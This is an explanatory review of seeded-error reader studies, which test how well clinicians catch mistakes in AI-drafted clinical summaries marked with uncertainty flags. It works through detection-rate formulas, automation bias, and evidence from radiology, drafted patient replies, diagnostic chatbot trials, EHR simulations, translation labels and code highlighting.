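# Seeded-error reader studies of clinical summaries with uncertainty highlighting

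## What a seeded-error reader study tests

A seeded-error reader study measures how well clinicians catch mistakes in computer-written clinical summaries. Researchers plant mistakes, called seeded errors, in the summaries and note the location and correct wording of each. They highlight some of these errors and leave the rest unmarked, then record which ones the clinicians find, how long they take and how much they trust the text. The clinicians are called readers, a term from radiology for the person who interprets films.

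These experiments are based on a workflow in which a large language model (an AI system that generates text) drafts a visit note or discharge summary from the source record (the notes, results and orders that document the patient's care). A clinician then reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial products that draft notes from consultations, observe that the reassurance offered with such tools is that a clinician signs the note. In an issue brief, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes the clinician's role as changing from decision-maker to AI reviewer and "the final filter", and warns that people do not always review machine output well.

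Some tools therefore use separate software to rate each statement in the draft and put a visible flag on those it rates as likely to be wrong. The flags should save a busy clinician from checking every line with equal care. Whether they do so safely depends on what the clinician does with the unflagged lines.

### One flagged summary

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a flagging layer of this sort and prints its complete output for one patient. A language model rates each sentence of a finished summary five times against the source as supported (1), partly supported (0.5) or unsupported (0). The software averages the five ratings and flags every sentence whose average is at or below a threshold. The team sets the threshold on documents with known labels, so that the chance that a summary contains an unflagged unsupported sentence stays under a chosen limit, 15% in their main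 experiments. For the printed example, the threshold was 0.70.

The patient is a 58-year-old man with heart failure who became short of breath while playing tennis on a hot day. The source record is a transcript of his clinic visit, and the summary has 33 sentences, six of them flagged. Two of the six are statements that the source record does not support (many papers call these hallucinations): an instruction to monitor his blood pressure and report changes, and a line saying that the nurse will come in to go over his medications. The other four are labeled as supported and cover the reason for a new heart drug, the advice to avoid salt, a follow-up appointment and a general promise of monitoring.

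| | Error | Correct statement |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flagged error: 2 | False flag: 4 |
| No flag | Unflagged error: 0 | Unflagged correct statement: 27 |

Every statement in a highlighted summary belongs in one of these four cells. Flag recall is the share of errors that are flagged, here 2 of 2. Flag precision is the share of flags that mark an error, here 2 of 6.

The count of two errors is uncertain because GPT-5, rather than clinicians, assigned the labels. Two very similar lines in the summary, about watching the patient and reporting to the physician, each scored 0.10. GPT-5 labelled the one about blood pressure unsupported and the more general one supported, and a clinician could reasonably disagree. The follow-up appointment, which counts as correct, had the lowest score in the summary, 0.00.

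The cell that matters most for safety, unflagged errors, is empty. A clinician who read only the six highlighted sentences and skipped the other 27 would have missed no errors, and clinicians could easily learn that habit from a series of documents like this one. To seed an unflagged error, a researcher could change the echocardiogram line from "low pumping function" to "normal pumping function" and leave it without a flag. The experiment tests which readers notice the change.

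Omissions do not fit the table, because when a summary leaves out important content from the source record, it has no sentence to mark. Bedi and colleagues highlight the source instead. In the same example, the software marked 6 of the 38 turns of the conversation, including both turns that GPT-5 had labelled as wrongly left out.

### Why researchers plant the errors

A typical summary contains too few natural errors, the ones the summarizing model made by itself, for a study to rely on them instead of planted ones. *Reverse Probing* (2026), a paper on flagging doubtful words in clinical text, uses a set of 100 model-written discharge summaries in which two medical experts marked an average of 1.14 unsupported passages per summary. Twenty such summaries, a fair amount of reading for one clinician, would contain about 23 errors. If flags covered 85% of them, three or four would be left unflagged,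 far too few to show how that clinician treats unflagged text.

Experts also disagree about which statements are errors. When two clinicians checked the same 228 sentences from hospital-course summaries for Bedi and colleagues, one marked 12 as unsupported and the other marked 6, and they agreed on only 4. It is unclear whether a reader who lets one of the ten disputed sentences stand has missed an error. Agreement was better on summaries of clinic visits (32 and 28 marked, 24 in common), so the amount of disagreement varies with the material. The number of errors also depends on the standard used to verify them. Fox and colleagues' automated search of 565 notes proposed 13,678 candidate errors, of which 618 remained after a filter for importance and a review by two AI models instructed to refute whatever they could. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending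 on the standard. A detection rate is the share of errors that readers identify or correct (each study must say which), and it is hard to interpret when the list of errors varies this much.

Radiology had the same problem with computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas on a medical image. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* points out that a trial in a working clinic cannot count the cancers radiologists miss, because radiologists don't know they have missed them, and a missed cancer may only be found at a later scan or when the patient has symptoms. Researchers can avoid this problem by using films whose outcomes they already know.

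Another reason to seed errors, which would hold even with perfect labels, is that flags do not land on natural errors at random. A glaring contradiction of the record is probably easy for both the software and the reader to catch, while a subtle one may get past both. So if readers catch more of the flagged natural errors than of the unflagged ones, the flags may have helped, or the flagged errors may just have been easier to catch. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) raises this problem for breast screening and concedes that the data may not be able to resolve it. With a seeded error, researchers can show the same wrong statement with a flag to some readers and without one to others.

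To get enough observations, researchers plant more errors than clinicians meet in practice, which is called enrichment. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so readers in an enriched study may catch a larger share of the errors than they would if errors were as rare as in everyday summaries.

### From flag accuracy to errors caught

Flag recall and flag precision describe the software. Neither settles whether review improves, because a flag corrects nothing until a reader acts on it, and because the absence of a flag may also change what the reader does. Write r for flag recall, d_f for the detection rate on flagged errors and d_u for the detection rate on unflagged errors. Then

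share of errors caught = r × d_f + (1 − r) × d_u

Strigini and colleagues use the same expression for breast screening, but write it in terms of failures. The reader's chance of missing a cancer is the average of the miss rates for cancers that the software marked and cancers that it did not, weighted by how often each occurs. In a summary study, the detection rate with highlighting should be compared with d_0, the detection rate of readers who see the same summaries without highlighting.

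For illustration, suppose readers catch 90% of flagged errors (d_f = 0.90), 30% of unflagged errors when highlighting is on (d_u = 0.30), and 50% of all errors when it is off (d_0 = 0.50). With flag recall of 0.85, towards the lower end of the 83 to 95% that Bedi and colleagues report for their software, readers using highlighting catch 0.765 + 0.045, or 81% of errors. With flag recall of 0.30, they catch 0.27 + 0.21, or 48%, so the hospital would do slightly better with highlighting off. Highlighting breaks even when flag recall equals (d_0 − d_u) / (d_f − d_u), which here is 0.20 / 0.60, or one third.

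| Flag recall | Caught if d_u = 0.30 | Caught if d_u stays at 0.50 | Caught without highlighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 48% | 62% | 50% |
| 1/3 | 50% | 63% | 50% |
| 0.85 | 81% | 84% | 50% |

The middle columns separate two effects that a single total combines. If readers stay as alert on unflagged text as they were without highlighting, flags help at any level of recall. The loss comes entirely from the drop in d_u and equals (1 − r) × (d_0 − d_u), which is 14 percentage points when recall is 0.30 and 3 when it is 0.85. The 3-point loss still matters. Out of 100 errors, 15 have no flag, and readers now catch four or five of those instead of seven or eight. The formula counts every error the same, so the 81% total overstates the benefit if the 15 include the wrong doses and the errors caught are mostly misplaced follow-up appointments.

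Better software does not necessarily improve review either. Strigini and colleagues give an example with invented but realistic figures, in which readers miss 18.9% of cancers overall. Cutting the software's misses on easy cancers by 90% lowers that only to 18.7%, because readers miss easy cancers almost as often when the software has marked them (14%) as when it has not (18%). The same cut on difficult cancers, where readers depend on the marks much more, lowers it to 17.1%.

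The break-even at one third assumes that readers behave the same way whatever the software's recall, and they may not. AHRQ notes that automation complacency, the tendency to monitor automated systems poorly, is worst with highly reliable systems. A clinician who has learned that the flags are nearly always complete has more reason to skip the unflagged text, so d_u may well fall as r rises, and a value measured with one tool does not transfer to another. The formula also omits false flags, which take up reading time, may teach readers to ignore flags (which lowers d_f), and may occasionally prompt a reader to "correct" a statement that was right.

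### Whether highlighting makes readers miss more of the rest

A seeded-error study mainly tests whether highlighting lowers d_u below d_0. The gap between d_f and d_u doesn't show whether it does. Suppose that a study uses only highlighted summaries, and readers detect 90% of flagged errors and 30% of unflagged ones. They may have missed the unflagged errors because they trusted the software too much, or those errors may be so hard to spot that readers would have caught only 30% of them without highlighting. Strigini and colleagues make this point about their index of how closely readers follow the machine, noting that reading with software that has failed is not the same as reading without software. The study therefore also needs a group that reads without highlighting.

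Highlighting could plausibly cause harm through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without enough checking. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* distinguishes two stages at which a mark on an image can mislead. It may draw the viewer's search to one area and away from others, and it may also sway the decision about something the viewer has already found. In one of the experiments, an incorrect mark made people more likely to see a cancer and call it benign. Similarly, someone reading a summary might never check the altered echocardiogram line, or might find it odd but accept it because the software had not flagged it.

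Flags could also raise d_u above d_0, either by freeing up time for the unflagged text or by reminding readers that the draft contains mistakes and so making them more careful. This is an empirical question, and the small clinician study that accompanies CARE, which had omissions as its main outcome, could not settle it.

### Radiology films and simulated records

Most of the method comes from radiology. In a multi-reader multi-case study, several radiologists interpret the same set of cases under each of the conditions being compared. *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests* describes it as the design that the US Food and Drug Administration requires for pre-market evaluation. It recommends showing the images in random order and often leaving a month or more between two readings of the same case, so that readers do not remember it. In a recent example, *Impact of artificial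 intelligence support on accuracy and reading time*, 18 radiologists read 360 breast examinations twice, once with AI support and once without. Biopsy or follow-up had confirmed the cancers and the benign cases.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, used this kind of study to examine cases where the software fails. An earlier trial had included only about 16 cancers that the software missed, so they assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, 20 of which the software had missed. Twenty readers saw the films with the software's marks and 19 others saw them without. On cancers where the software had placed no mark, readers with the software's marks decided to call the woman back for tests 21% of the time, against 46% for readers without them. This is the pattern of d_u far below d_0.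 But the two groups were not drawn at random from one pool, and the readers with marks also did somewhat worse on cancers that the software had marked correctly (81% against 90%, a difference that could be chance). Weaker readers may therefore account for some of the 25-point gap, though probably not all of it.

Radiologists select films with a known outcome because they cannot plant a cancer in a patient. Simulated health records are closer to seeding, because the researchers write the hazards themselves. *Use of simulation to assess electronic health record safety* (2013) used a simulated intensive-care record, and only 32% of participants recognised an inappropriate antibiotic dose. Stephenson, Gorsuch and colleagues (2014), in *Participation in EHR based simulation improves recognition of patient safety issues*, built two such records with 14 safety issues in each and gave 116 trainees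 ten minutes to review one. The trainees recognised about 39% of the issues. Afterwards the team went through the missed items with each trainee, and the 25 who came back for the other record improved from about 40% to about 63%. This matters for studies that test the same readers with and without highlighting, because if the readers learn the answers between sessions, the second session measures the effect of that learning as well as the effect of the highlighting.

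## What clinicians catch when nothing is highlighted

Highlighting has to raise the detection rate above d_0, the rate without highlighting, which the worked example above set at 50%. Experiments on related tasks suggest that 50% may be too high. In these experiments, physicians edited drafted replies to patients, diagnosed written cases with a chatbot's advice, or looked through an intensive-care record for problems, but none checked a summary against its source record.

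### Drafted replies to patients

Answering a patient's message from an AI-written draft is the task closest to signing an AI-written note. The patient writes to the clinic through an online portal, a language model drafts the reply, and the physician edits and sends it. Biro and colleagues simulated this work for a paper in *npj Digital Medicine* in April 2025. According to PcMED Project's summary of the paper, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers gave 18 messages with drafts to 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Four of the drafts contained errors. The researchers checked whether each error was still in the physician's final reply.

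Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft had a typo in a medication's name, and another gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general information about stomach viruses in reply to a message about a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

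At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and Epocrates gives the range as 13 to 15. Five physicians picked up the ketoacidosis, which puts that draft at the top of the range. Only one physician corrected all four drafts. PcMED Project puts the average share of errors missed at 66.6%, so the detection rate was about one third. (The counts for the separate drafts imply a slightly lower rate. Fifteen misses on one draft and at least 13 on each of the others make at least 54 out of 80, or 67.5%.)

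Seven to nine of the physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft without any edits. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four per draft edited the reply but left the error in. Counting any edit as a detection would have wrongly recorded them as catching the error.

With only 20 readers, the experiment can't rank the errors by difficulty. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis, and at most seven caught any other error. Still, it is striking that they caught the misspelled drug name about as rarely as the emergencies. Some may have noticed the typo but left it because the patient would know what it meant, and the scoring counted only corrections. That could explain the low score for the typo, but not for the error involving the child.

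In a survey after the task, 95% of the same physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% trustworthy, 75% safe to use and 70% accurate, and 80% agreed that the drafts reduced their mental workload. All but one of the physicians had sent a fictitious patient a reply with an error in it, including at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians' vigilance dropped because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound, a proportion the researchers chose. That is plausible, but all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts, so we can't tell from the experiment how many would have overlooked the ketoacidosis when writing the reply themselves. Some may also have been unaware that the vaccination guidance had changed, so the one-third detection rate may reflect gaps in knowledge as well as inattention. This is less of a problem for a highlighting study than it sounds,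 because d_0 covers everything readers miss in unmarked text, whatever the reason. But it matters for predicting what a flag could add, since a flag on the vaccination advice helps only a physician who knows the current guidance or looks it up.

### Diagnosing with flawed advice

Two trials led from Lahore University of Management Sciences planted errors in a chatbot's diagnostic advice. The participants were physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using language models. The trial reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, whose course had lasted 20 hours and covered critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned 22 of them to receive the original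 recommendations and the other 22 to receive a version with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%, with an adjusted difference of 18.3 points. These averages appear to include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference in the main score on the three flawed cases was about twice as large, or about 28 points. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians assigned to flawed advice may never have read it.

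These scores can't be converted into a detection rate, because graders didn't score whether physicians noticed that ChatGPT was wrong. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), each physician named three possible diagnoses, listed findings for and against them, chose a leading diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Plausible diagnoses earned one point each, and most other items earned one point for a partly correct answer and two for a fully correct one. A physician could therefore spot the flaw but lose points for not working out the right diagnosis, or ignore ChatGPT and get full marks by solving the case alone.

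The team attributes the drop in scores to automation bias. That probably explains some of it, but the trial had no group working without ChatGPT. The comparison group scored 84.9% with correct advice, and physicians working alone may well have scored lower. If so, the 14-point drop combines the loss of good advice with the harm done by bad advice.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, as the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes it, leaves the same question open. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 images, to establish the product's credibility, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced readers. Experience clearly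 protected readers to some extent, but these figures don't show how accurately any of them would have rated those 12 images with no suggestion, which is the figure that corresponds to d_0.

### A warning light on the advice

The preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) then tested a way to reduce the harm from such errors. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, everyone's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a behavioral nudge, a change in presentation that steers people without restricting their choices. The nudge combined a statement of ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical test sets with a traffic light beside each recommendation.

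ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes how the light worked. Three language models, one of them GPT-5.1 itself, each gave a confidence rating for the recommendation. The light was red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange in between. The physicians read recommendations that the researchers had generated beforehand instead of chatting with a live model, so they all saw the same text.

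Physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The nudge contained no medical facts about the patient, so if it raised scores, some of the unaided group's mistakes came from too little checking rather than too little knowledge, even though their training had included evaluating the output of such models. The interval is wide, though, and a true gain of one or two points would hardly justify the space the nudge takes up on the screen.

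The 7.6 points also combine results for flawed and sound recommendations, so on their own they don't show whether physicians rejected more of the bad advice or reasoned a little more carefully about every case. Because the physicians saw the accuracy statement and the light together, the trial can't separate the effects of the two.

A traffic light resembles a flag, except that it rates a whole recommendation and every recommendation gets a color. Because the nudge group saw no unmarked advice, the trial provides little evidence about d_u, the detection rate on unflagged errors.

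### Why judging advice differs from checking a summary

A physician diagnosing a vignette has the complaint, the history, the examination and the first test results on the page, and has to reason out the answer from them. Someone checking a summary has to find the answer in the source record. Seeing that "normal pumping function" contradicts an echocardiogram report takes no diagnostic skill, but the reader has to open the report, and the sentence looks ordinary until they do.

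Physicians can also form their own opinion of a vignette before reading the chatbot's and compare the two, but they can't work out by judgment alone which dose a patient went home on. A reader may question a dose that is ten times too high, but a wrong dose within the normal range doesn't look unusual.

Scoring also differs. Several diagnoses may be defensible, so the Lahore trials needed partial credit and graders who did not know which group a physician was in. With a seeded error in a summary, researchers can count how many readers found it. The Lahore results are good evidence that trained physicians still follow some bad advice from a machine, but a value of d_0 for summaries has to come from a task that involves more searching.

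### Problems planted in an intensive-care record

The simulations at Oregon Health and Science University come closer in this respect, although they involved no AI. The trainees described above, who recognised about 39% of 14 safety issues in ten minutes, were working in a copy of their hospital's own record software. They received a short written description of the patient and had to find everything else themselves in hourly vital signs, laboratory results, medication records and notes. In the 2013 pilot, the researchers asked the trainees to prepare to hand the patient over to a colleague, without telling them that the case contained known problems, and then marked which problems the trainees mentioned in a spoken presentation.

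That pilot had 38 participants, who recognised 41% of the issues on average, with individual scores from 6% to 73%. Recognition rose only moderately with seniority, from 35% among first-year trainees to 41% among residents and 50% among fellows, the most senior group. Stephenson and colleagues included the pilot's data in their larger sample of 116, where it makes up about a third, so the close agreement between 41% and 39% is weaker confirmation than it looks.

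Trainees in the pilot did worst on over-sedation, which 16% recognised, and best on poor blood sugar control, which 68% recognised. In the larger sample, 22% of first-time participants recognised over-sedation and 21% recognised an antibiotic dose that was wrong for the patient's kidney function. To catch the dosing error, a trainee had to connect the medication record with the laboratory results. Results for trends in blood pressure and other vital signs were less consistent. In the pilot, 29% recognised the change that pointed to a new bout of sepsis, while 53% in the larger sample, which pooled two different cases, recognised a significant change in the patient's circulation.

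While building the pilot case, the researchers mistakenly entered 20% basophils in a blood count instead of 20% band forms. Both are types of white blood cell, but basophils normally make up only about 1% of the total. One of the 14 people who worked on the case in the first round of testing noticed the error. This is the closest these simulations come to an error in a summary, since it was a wrong value in an otherwise credible document. It suggests that readers who are busy with something else can miss odd values on the screen, though 14 people and one error are too few to estimate how often.

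The trainees' screen use may partly explain the misses. They visited an average of 16 screens for about 36 seconds each, and those who opened more screens found more issues. This is only a correlation, though, and better trainees may simply work faster. The retest by Stephenson and colleagues is stronger evidence, because the debriefing had shown the 25 returning trainees where to find the relevant information. Among first-time participants, 21% recognized the wrong antibiotic dose and 22% recognized over-sedation, compared with 48% and 47% of the returning trainees. The returning trainees could not have remembered the answers, because the second patient was new to them. But the debriefing also covered correct dosing, so it may have improved their knowledge as well as their search.

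The problems in these records were mostly failures of care. The antibiotic entry, for example, accurately stated a dose that the patient should not have been getting. Finding such a problem takes clinical judgment as well as searching, whereas a reader checking a summary only has to notice that the summary and the record disagree, so summary errors should be easier to catch. But the trainees had only the record to rely on, while a clinician with a fluent summary may not open the record at all.

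### What counted as a catch

| Experiment | Unmarked material | What earned credit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 18 drafted replies, 4 with errors | Removing the error before sending | About one third of errors caught |
| *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* | Advice on 6 cases, 3 flawed | Quality of the diagnostic reasoning | 73.3%, against 84.9% with sound advice |
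| Qazi and colleagues, group without the nudge | Advice on 6 cases, 3 flawed | Quality of the diagnostic reasoning | 7.6 points below the group with the nudge |
| Stephenson and colleagues, first attempt | Record with 14 safety issues | Raising the issue in a spoken presentation | About 39% of issues recognised |

Only the message and record experiments produced detection rates, and both probably understate what people noticed. They counted an error as missed if a physician saw the misspelled drug name but ignored it, or if a trainee noticed the sedation score but thought it not worth mentioning. An error left alone does the same harm to the patient whether or not the clinician noticed it, but the difference matters for designing flags. A flag can direct attention to a passage, but it may do little for a reader who has already seen the problem and dismissed it.

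The two rates also lower the break-even point in the earlier example, where highlighting broke even at a flag recall of one third. With the other figures unchanged, the break-even recall is 15% if d_0 is 39%, as in Oregon, and about 6% if d_0 is one third, as in the message experiment. The example's 30% detection rate on unflagged errors is a serious loss of vigilance when d_0 is 50% but almost no loss when d_0 is one third.

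## What highlighting does to the errors it marks and the errors it misses

Flags should draw attention to the errors they mark and so raise d_f, the detection rate for flagged errors. They may also lower d_u, the detection rate for unflagged errors, if readers treat unmarked text as already checked. Perhaps no study has yet measured both effects with errors planted in clinical summaries. The closest evidence comes from a small trial of flagged clinical summaries with naturally occurring errors, and from experiments on translations, computer code and medical questions.

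### What a missing flag tells the reader

Readers have a reason to relax on unmarked text. In the hospital-course summaries Bedi and colleagues used to test CARE, the flagging software described above, GPT-5 labeled 6.1% of sentences as unsupported. CARE flagged 13.5% of all sentences and 85.7% of the unsupported ones. In 1,000 sentences, it would flag 52 of the 61 unsupported sentences and 83 supported ones, leaving 9 unsupported sentences among the 865 without a flag. The chance that a sentence is unsupported is about 39% if it has a flag and 1% if it doesn't, compared with 6% overall.

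A missing flag is evidence that a sentence is supported, so a busy clinician could sensibly spend less time on unmarked sentences. But about 1% of unmarked sentences are still unsupported. The summaries average about 17 sentences, and about one summary in eight contained an unsupported sentence that the software had not flagged. A clinician who signed ten summaries a day and skipped all the unmarked text would sign at least one such sentence on most days.

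Highlighting could lower detection of unflagged errors by taking up the reader's time as well as by encouraging trust in unmarked text. In the example above, 83 of the 135 flags are false, and the reader has to check the source record to dismiss each one. Fewer false flags would help a reader who is short of time, but they might make a reader who skips unmarked text miss more errors, because a tool whose flags are usually right is easier to trust about the text it leaves unmarked.

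### Clinicians reviewing flagged summaries

Bedi and colleagues tested their software in March and April 2026 with three clinicians, all of whom co-wrote the paper. Each clinician reviewed 25 summaries of clinic visits or hospital stays, for 75 reviews in total. Flags were shown in 37 reviews, chosen at random, and not in the other 38. In each review, the clinician read the source record and the summary, highlighted any important source sentences missing from the summary, and then edited the summary. Red flags marked summary sentences that the software classed as doubtful, and blue flags marked source sentences that it classed as important but missing from the summary. The errors all occurred naturally rather than being seeded, and GPT-5 labeled them.

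The paper's main result is that coverage of omissions rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, but an omission counted as covered if either the clinician highlighted it or the software displayed it. The software's flags alone covered 56.7% of omissions, so a clinician who highlighted nothing would have scored higher than the control reviews. The share that clinicians highlighted themselves rose from 50.4% to 60.3% (one-sided p = 0.08, or roughly 0.16 two-sided). One clinician's share barely changed (70% to 71%), while the other two clinicians' shares rose from 63% to 76% and from 20% to 33%.

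The published averages allow a rough estimate of d_f and d_u, the detection rates for flagged and unflagged omissions. With flags on, clinicians found 60.3% of all omissions. This included 22.3% that were unflagged, which leaves 38.0% that were flagged. The software flagged 56.7% of all omissions and missed 43.3%, so clinicians found about 67% of the flagged omissions (38.0/56.7) and about 52% of the unflagged ones (22.3/43.3).

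| What clinicians did | Flagged errors | Unflagged errors | All errors, reviews without flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted an omission in the source record | about 67% | about 52% | 50.4% |
| Removed or rewrote an unsupported sentence | 51% | 58% | 47% |

For omissions, the results are close to what a designer would hope for. Clinicians found more of the flagged omissions, and they found unflagged ones about as often as clinicians working without flags found omissions in general. But the 52% estimate for d_u is imprecise. The paper's 95% interval for the 22.3% runs from 15% to 30%, which puts d_u between about 35% and 69%, so the data are also consistent with a serious loss of vigilance. The unflagged omissions may also have been easier to find than average, in which case vigilance could have dropped even if d_u is 52%. And the study told clinicians to search the source for missing content,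 an instruction they wouldn't get when signing a discharge summary at the end of a shift.

The 67% figure for flagged omissions could be too low, because clinicians might not bother to highlight a sentence that the software had already colored blue. It could also be too high, if clinicians simply copied the software's marks. They highlighted 52% of all the omission flags, although only about 18% of those flags marked a real omission by GPT-5's labels. The clinicians' own highlights agreed with GPT-5 even less often, at 15%. Much of what the study records as a miss or a false alarm may be disagreement about which details matter.

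Clinicians removed or rewrote 56% of unsupported statements when flags were on and 47% when flags were off. If the flags caused that gain, it should show up mainly in the flagged statements, yet clinicians edited 51% of the flagged ones and 58% of the unflagged ones. Bedi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the gain to the flags. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which changes every sentence, flagged or not, and would push the two rates together.

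It is also possible that few of these errors were flagged. If the three percentages come from one pool of sentences, flags must have covered about 30% of the errors for 51% and 58% to average to 56% (rounding allows 14% to 43%). The current software flags 86% to 88% of errors in the same two kinds of document, but the clinicians saw output from an earlier version, so a figure as low as 30% can't be ruled out. The percentages may instead be averages over reviews, in which case this calculation doesn't work.

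Reviews took 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without, even though the flagged reviews put about 25 extra marks on the source record. The intervals are a minute or more wide on each side, so flags could still modestly shorten or lengthen reviews. When GPT-5 relabeled 70 of the finished summaries, editing had cut the omission rate by about 12 percentage points both with flags and without. The blue flags apparently did not lead clinicians to put more of the flagged information into the text that the next doctor would read, although the results of the highlighting step alone would have suggested a clear success.

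### When the label is the only clue

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) studied 65 physicians who knew no Chinese and so could not check the Chinese text themselves. They read 28 English sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, each with a Chinese version from Google Translate, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who reads only Chinese. All the physicians first judged the sentences without help. Then 30 judged them again with a quality label from an automatic rating system, and 35 judged them again with a backtranslation, in which Google Translate turns its own Chinese back into English.

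The label had three possible values: consistent with the source, most of the meaning retained, or only some of it preserved. Three bilingual physicians had separately rated the clinical risk of each translation and judged nine of them to pose a moderate, high or life-threatening risk. Only two of the nine got the lowest label. Five got the middle one, and the other two got "consistent", so the label missed their errors and also presented the translations as accurate.

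The labels still improved the main score, confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds the physician's confidence for a correct decision and subtracts it for a wrong one. The score rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with backtranslation. Physicians with labels were better at approving adequate translations, but those with backtranslations did much better on the risky ones.

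| Sentence in the discharge instructions | Clinical risk of the translation | Label | Correct decisions with label | Correct decisions with backtranslation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and three drugs | Life-threatening | Preserves only some | 80% | 97% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | Retains most | 53% | 94% |
| Surgeons drained the knee | High | Retains most | 37% | 91% |

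When the label carried its strongest warning, four in five physicians rejected the translation. When it mildly reassured them about a dangerous translation, about half or more gave the patient the knee instruction, and nearly half gave the antibiotic instruction. This pattern resembles high detection of flagged errors (d_f) and low detection of unflagged ones (d_u). It doesn't show that the labels lowered detection, because Mehandru and colleagues give no figures for these sentences from the first round, when the same physicians saw no labels. Physicians who can't read Chinese may have approved the knee sentence just as often without a label, since the English is short and looks easy to translate.

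The physicians also had little choice but to follow the label, so the experiment shows how much reassurance affects people who cannot check it. A clinician with a flagged summary can open the source record, but one who has ten minutes and a 300-page record may have little more chance to check. The success of backtranslation suggests a remedy. It gave physicians a text they could read and compare with the original, so they could find the discrepancy themselves. A summary tool could do something similar by showing the relevant source passage next to each statement, including the unflagged ones.

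The difference between the two scores matters when designing a study of highlighting. Most sentences in a summary are sound, so a display that makes readers faster and more confident about those sentences can raise an overall score even while readers miss the dangerous errors.

### Edits to marked and unmarked text

Programmers who accept code from an AI system do a job more like the clinician's, since they can read the draft and test it. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with a flawed solution from OpenAI's Codex model and a ten-minute limit. Every programmer did one task without highlighting, one with highlights on the tokens (words or fragments of code) to which Codex had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights from what the researchers call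 an edit model. For the edit model, six other programmers had fixed each solution beforehand, and the researchers highlighted whatever at least four of them had changed. These highlights came close to marking the true errors.

Programmers changed 65% of the tokens that the edit model highlighted. Those who saw the same tokens without highlighting changed 47%. Because the code was the same in both conditions, the 18-point difference is one of the better estimates of what highlighting adds when readers would often have caught the error anyway. Highlighting low-probability tokens had almost no effect. Programmers changed 26% of them with highlighting and 23% without. Codex assigns low probabilities wherever there are many acceptable ways to continue, such as when naming a new variable, so these highlights often marked correct code. One participant found them so frequent that they became noise.

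The paper also reports that 87.1% of unhighlighted tokens were left unchanged when the edit model was on, compared with 79.3% of all tokens when there was no highlighting, a highly significant difference. Most or all of this difference may come from which tokens were counted, rather than from neglect of the unmarked code. The 79.3% includes the faulty tokens that the edit model would have highlighted, while the 87.1% excludes them. The paper's other averages imply that the highlights covered about 23% of tokens. In a rough calculation, removing those tokens from the no-highlighting figure raises it to about 87% as well.

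One of the three tasks happened to contain an unmarked error that mattered. The program was supposed to convert a number to base 7, and Codex's version added a stray zero to every answer. The edit model highlighted the zero. Deleting it made the program pass every test the participants could run, but the program still failed in one special case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with this highlight submitted the incomplete fix, compared with two of the eleven who had no highlighting and three of the ten with low-probability highlights. Those numbers are far too small to show a difference. The three with the edit model's highlight submitted after 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for the two without highlighting. Vasconcelos and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of overreliance that needs more study.

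The ten-minute limit makes even that comparison hard to interpret. Across all the tasks, 70% of programmers without highlighting ran out of time, compared with 44% of those with the edit model, so more people with the edit model probably finished a program that could then be wrong. Programmers with the edit model passed 50% of the tests on average, compared with 38% for those without highlighting, but that difference could be due to chance.

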